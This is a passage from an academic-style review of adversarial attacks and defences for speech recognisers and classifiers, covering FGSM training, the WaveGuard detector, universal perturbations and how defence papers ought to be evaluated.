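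To fix this, Wong and colleagues start from a random perturbation within the bound, take a slightly longer step of 1.25ε, and clip the result to the bound. If ε = 0.01 and a sample starts 0.004 above its original value, an upward step of 0.0125 is clipped to +0.01, while a downward step ends at −0.0085, a value ordinary FGSM would never produce. With this change and other measures to speed up training, they trained a CIFAR-10 classifier in six minutes that kept about 45% accuracy under PGD. They also recommend checking accuracy under PGD during training and stopping if it collapses.

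Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, found that the random start does not prevent the collapse at larger bounds. They argue that it helps mainly by making the average perturbation smaller. Their remedy adds a training penalty when the gradients at nearby points differ, because those differences make a single step unreliable.

The audio evidence is less clear. Joshi and colleagues report only the finished models, so a sudden collapse during training would not show, and FGSM training left some protection against iterated attacks. They also drew a new ε for every update. With values up to 0.01, accuracy was 89.1% on clean recordings and 89.5% under FGSM at ε = 0.01, so the suspicious advantage on attacked recordings nearly vanished, but accuracy under iterated FGSM at the same ε was still only 24.5%. The advantage returned when the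 values went up to 0.1.

### Detecting universal and per-recording attacks

A defender can also try to detect an attack instead of correcting the answer. *WaveGuard* transcribes each recording before and after a transformation and raises an alarm if the transcripts differ too much. The idea is that a small change to the sound hardly affects the transcript of ordinary speech but often changes the transcript of an adversarial recording.

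The tests used 100 recordings for each attack. Three attacks aimed at a chosen sentence and computed a new perturbation for each recording. The fourth was the universal attack of Neekhara and colleagues. The next table gives detection accuracy before and after the attacker takes the defence into account. Guessing would score 50%.

| Transformation | Per-recording attacks | Universal attack | Adaptive per-recording attack, bound 500 |
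|---|---|---|---|
| Lower sampling rate, then restore it | 100% | 88% | 50.0% |
| Round to 6 bits | 95–99% | 88% | 50.0% |
| Filter out high and low frequencies | 99.5–100% | 86% | 50.0% |
| Convert to mel spectrogram and back | 100% | 92% | 95.5% |
| Linear predictive coding | 100% | 83% | 86.0% |

(Linear predictive coding describes speech by the changing shape of the vocal tract and rebuilds the sound from that description.)

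The universal attack was harder to detect than targeted attacks with every transformation. *WaveGuard* explains this by the attack's goal. A targeted attack replaces the transcript with an unrelated sentence, so undoing the attack changes the transcript a lot. A universal attack only garbles the original words, so the transcripts before and after the transformation may still have much in common. The perturbation also garbled only 81% of recordings badly enough to count as a success, and in those it hardly affected, there would be little change to detect.

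The adaptive attacker tries to make the recogniser output the chosen sentence both before and after the transformation. Filtering was the easiest defence to defeat, as it raised the average peak of the perturbation only from 81 to 92 in 16-bit values. The last two transformations resisted the attack at a bound of 500, or about 0.015 on the scale from −1 to 1. They failed when the attacker raised the bound to 4,000, with perturbations that peaked at 2,461 and 2,167 on average. These perturbations are loud, so the two transformations force the attacker to add much more noise.

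This evidence covers only targeted attacks computed separately for each recording. *WaveGuard* does not test a universal perturbation designed to pass the detector. Such a perturbation would have to make both transcripts wrong in a similar way, but would not have to produce any particular sentence. That could make the attack easier than a targeted one, or it could be harder because one signal has to work on every recording.

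### Can a defence remove or learn a fixed signal?

A universal perturbation adds the same signal to every attacked recording, which gives a defender an advantage that FGSM does not. The defender can subtract the signal if they know it and its position, and may be able to estimate an unknown signal by averaging attacked recordings.

Suppose a defender has 1,000 attacked recordings with a speech level of 0.05 and a perturbation level of 0.003. If the recordings are unrelated, averaging them sample by sample reduces the speech level to about 0.05/√1,000, or 0.0016, while the perturbation stays at 0.003, almost twice as strong as the remaining speech. This works only if the perturbation starts at the same point and has the same loudness in every recording. Random delays or room echoes would blur the average.

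Training on a known perturbation should also be easier than training on FGSM recordings, since the model has only one signal to learn. But an attacker can then compute a new perturbation. In 2016, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues retrained the image network VGG-F for five passes, adding one of ten universal perturbations to about half of the images. A new perturbation computed for the retrained network fooled it on 76.2% of images, compared with 93.7% before retraining. After a second round of retraining the rate was 80.0%, and further rounds did no better than the first.

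Testing only the ten perturbations used in training would probably have made the defence look much stronger. The new perturbation tested whether the network resisted universal perturbations in general, and the network mostly did not.

*Continual Audio Deepfake Detection via Universal Adversarial Perturbation* (2025) uses the fact that a detector can learn a fixed signal to help it remember older kinds of synthetic speech, which it tends to forget when developers train it on newer ones. Storing all the old recordings would prevent this but takes space and may raise privacy problems. The method instead keeps one UAP computed on the old detector, adds it to the features of genuine speech during later training, and labels the result "fake" to stand in for the missing recordings.

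The researchers trained a detector on three collections in turn, then averaged its equal error rate over all three. The method lowered this average from 16.0% to 8.3%, and from 10.9% to 8.5% with the collections in reverse order. In the first order, the detector retained more from the oldest collection, where its error fell from 17.3% to 2.4%, but it learned the latest fakes less well, and its error on the newest collection rose from 2.8% to 9.5%.

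The UAP may account for only part of the result, because the method also penalises the new detector for departing from the old one's outputs, including on genuine speech without the UAP. The published comparison does not separate the two effects. The study never tests the finished detector against FGSM or a new UAP, so its results show how well the detector retains what it learned earlier, not how well it resists attack.

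### What may a defence paper claim?

A model's accuracy under any one attack is an upper limit on its accuracy under the worst perturbation within the same bound. If a model is right on 95% of recordings after FGSM, its worst-case accuracy is at most 95% and could be zero.

A defence can be much less accurate under a stronger attack than under FGSM. Chen and colleagues combined PGD training with a transformation that randomly groups similar frames of a recording's features and replaces each group with its average. At ε = 0.002, accuracy was 95.06% under FGSM and 85.50% under 100 steps of PGD, both with gradients averaged over 50 random groupings. On a subset of 1,000 recordings, they then tuned the step size and averaged over 275 groupings, which took 27,500 gradients per recording. Accuracy fell to 60.62%, and strengthening the attack further did not lower it.

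That is still better than the 47.0% they measured for PGD training alone, so the defence seems to help. The 60.62% is much better evidence than the 95.06%, though another kind of attack could lower accuracy further. Kenansville, an attack that removes parts of the signal instead of following a gradient, reduced accuracy to 39.94% with this defence and 0.03% with PGD training alone.

Testing a defence only against FGSM can show that it withstands one gradient step at the stated bound, with the stated loss and model. A paper reporting this result should also state whether the gradient passed through the defence. The result is useful if the attacker is limited to one step, for instance by computing time, but it does not establish resistance to other attacks within the same bound.

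What a defence shows by stopping a UAP depends on where the perturbation came from. If it came from another model, the result shows only that this perturbation did not transfer. If it came from the same model before the defence was added, the result shows that the defence disrupts an existing perturbation. To claim resistance to universal attacks, a researcher has to compute new ones against the defended system, preferably with several methods and starting points. None of the three audio defence studies did this. Joshi and colleagues used perturbations from another model, *WaveGuard* used one computed without the detector, and Chen and colleagues left out universal attacks because the code was not public and the attacks were hard to reproduce.
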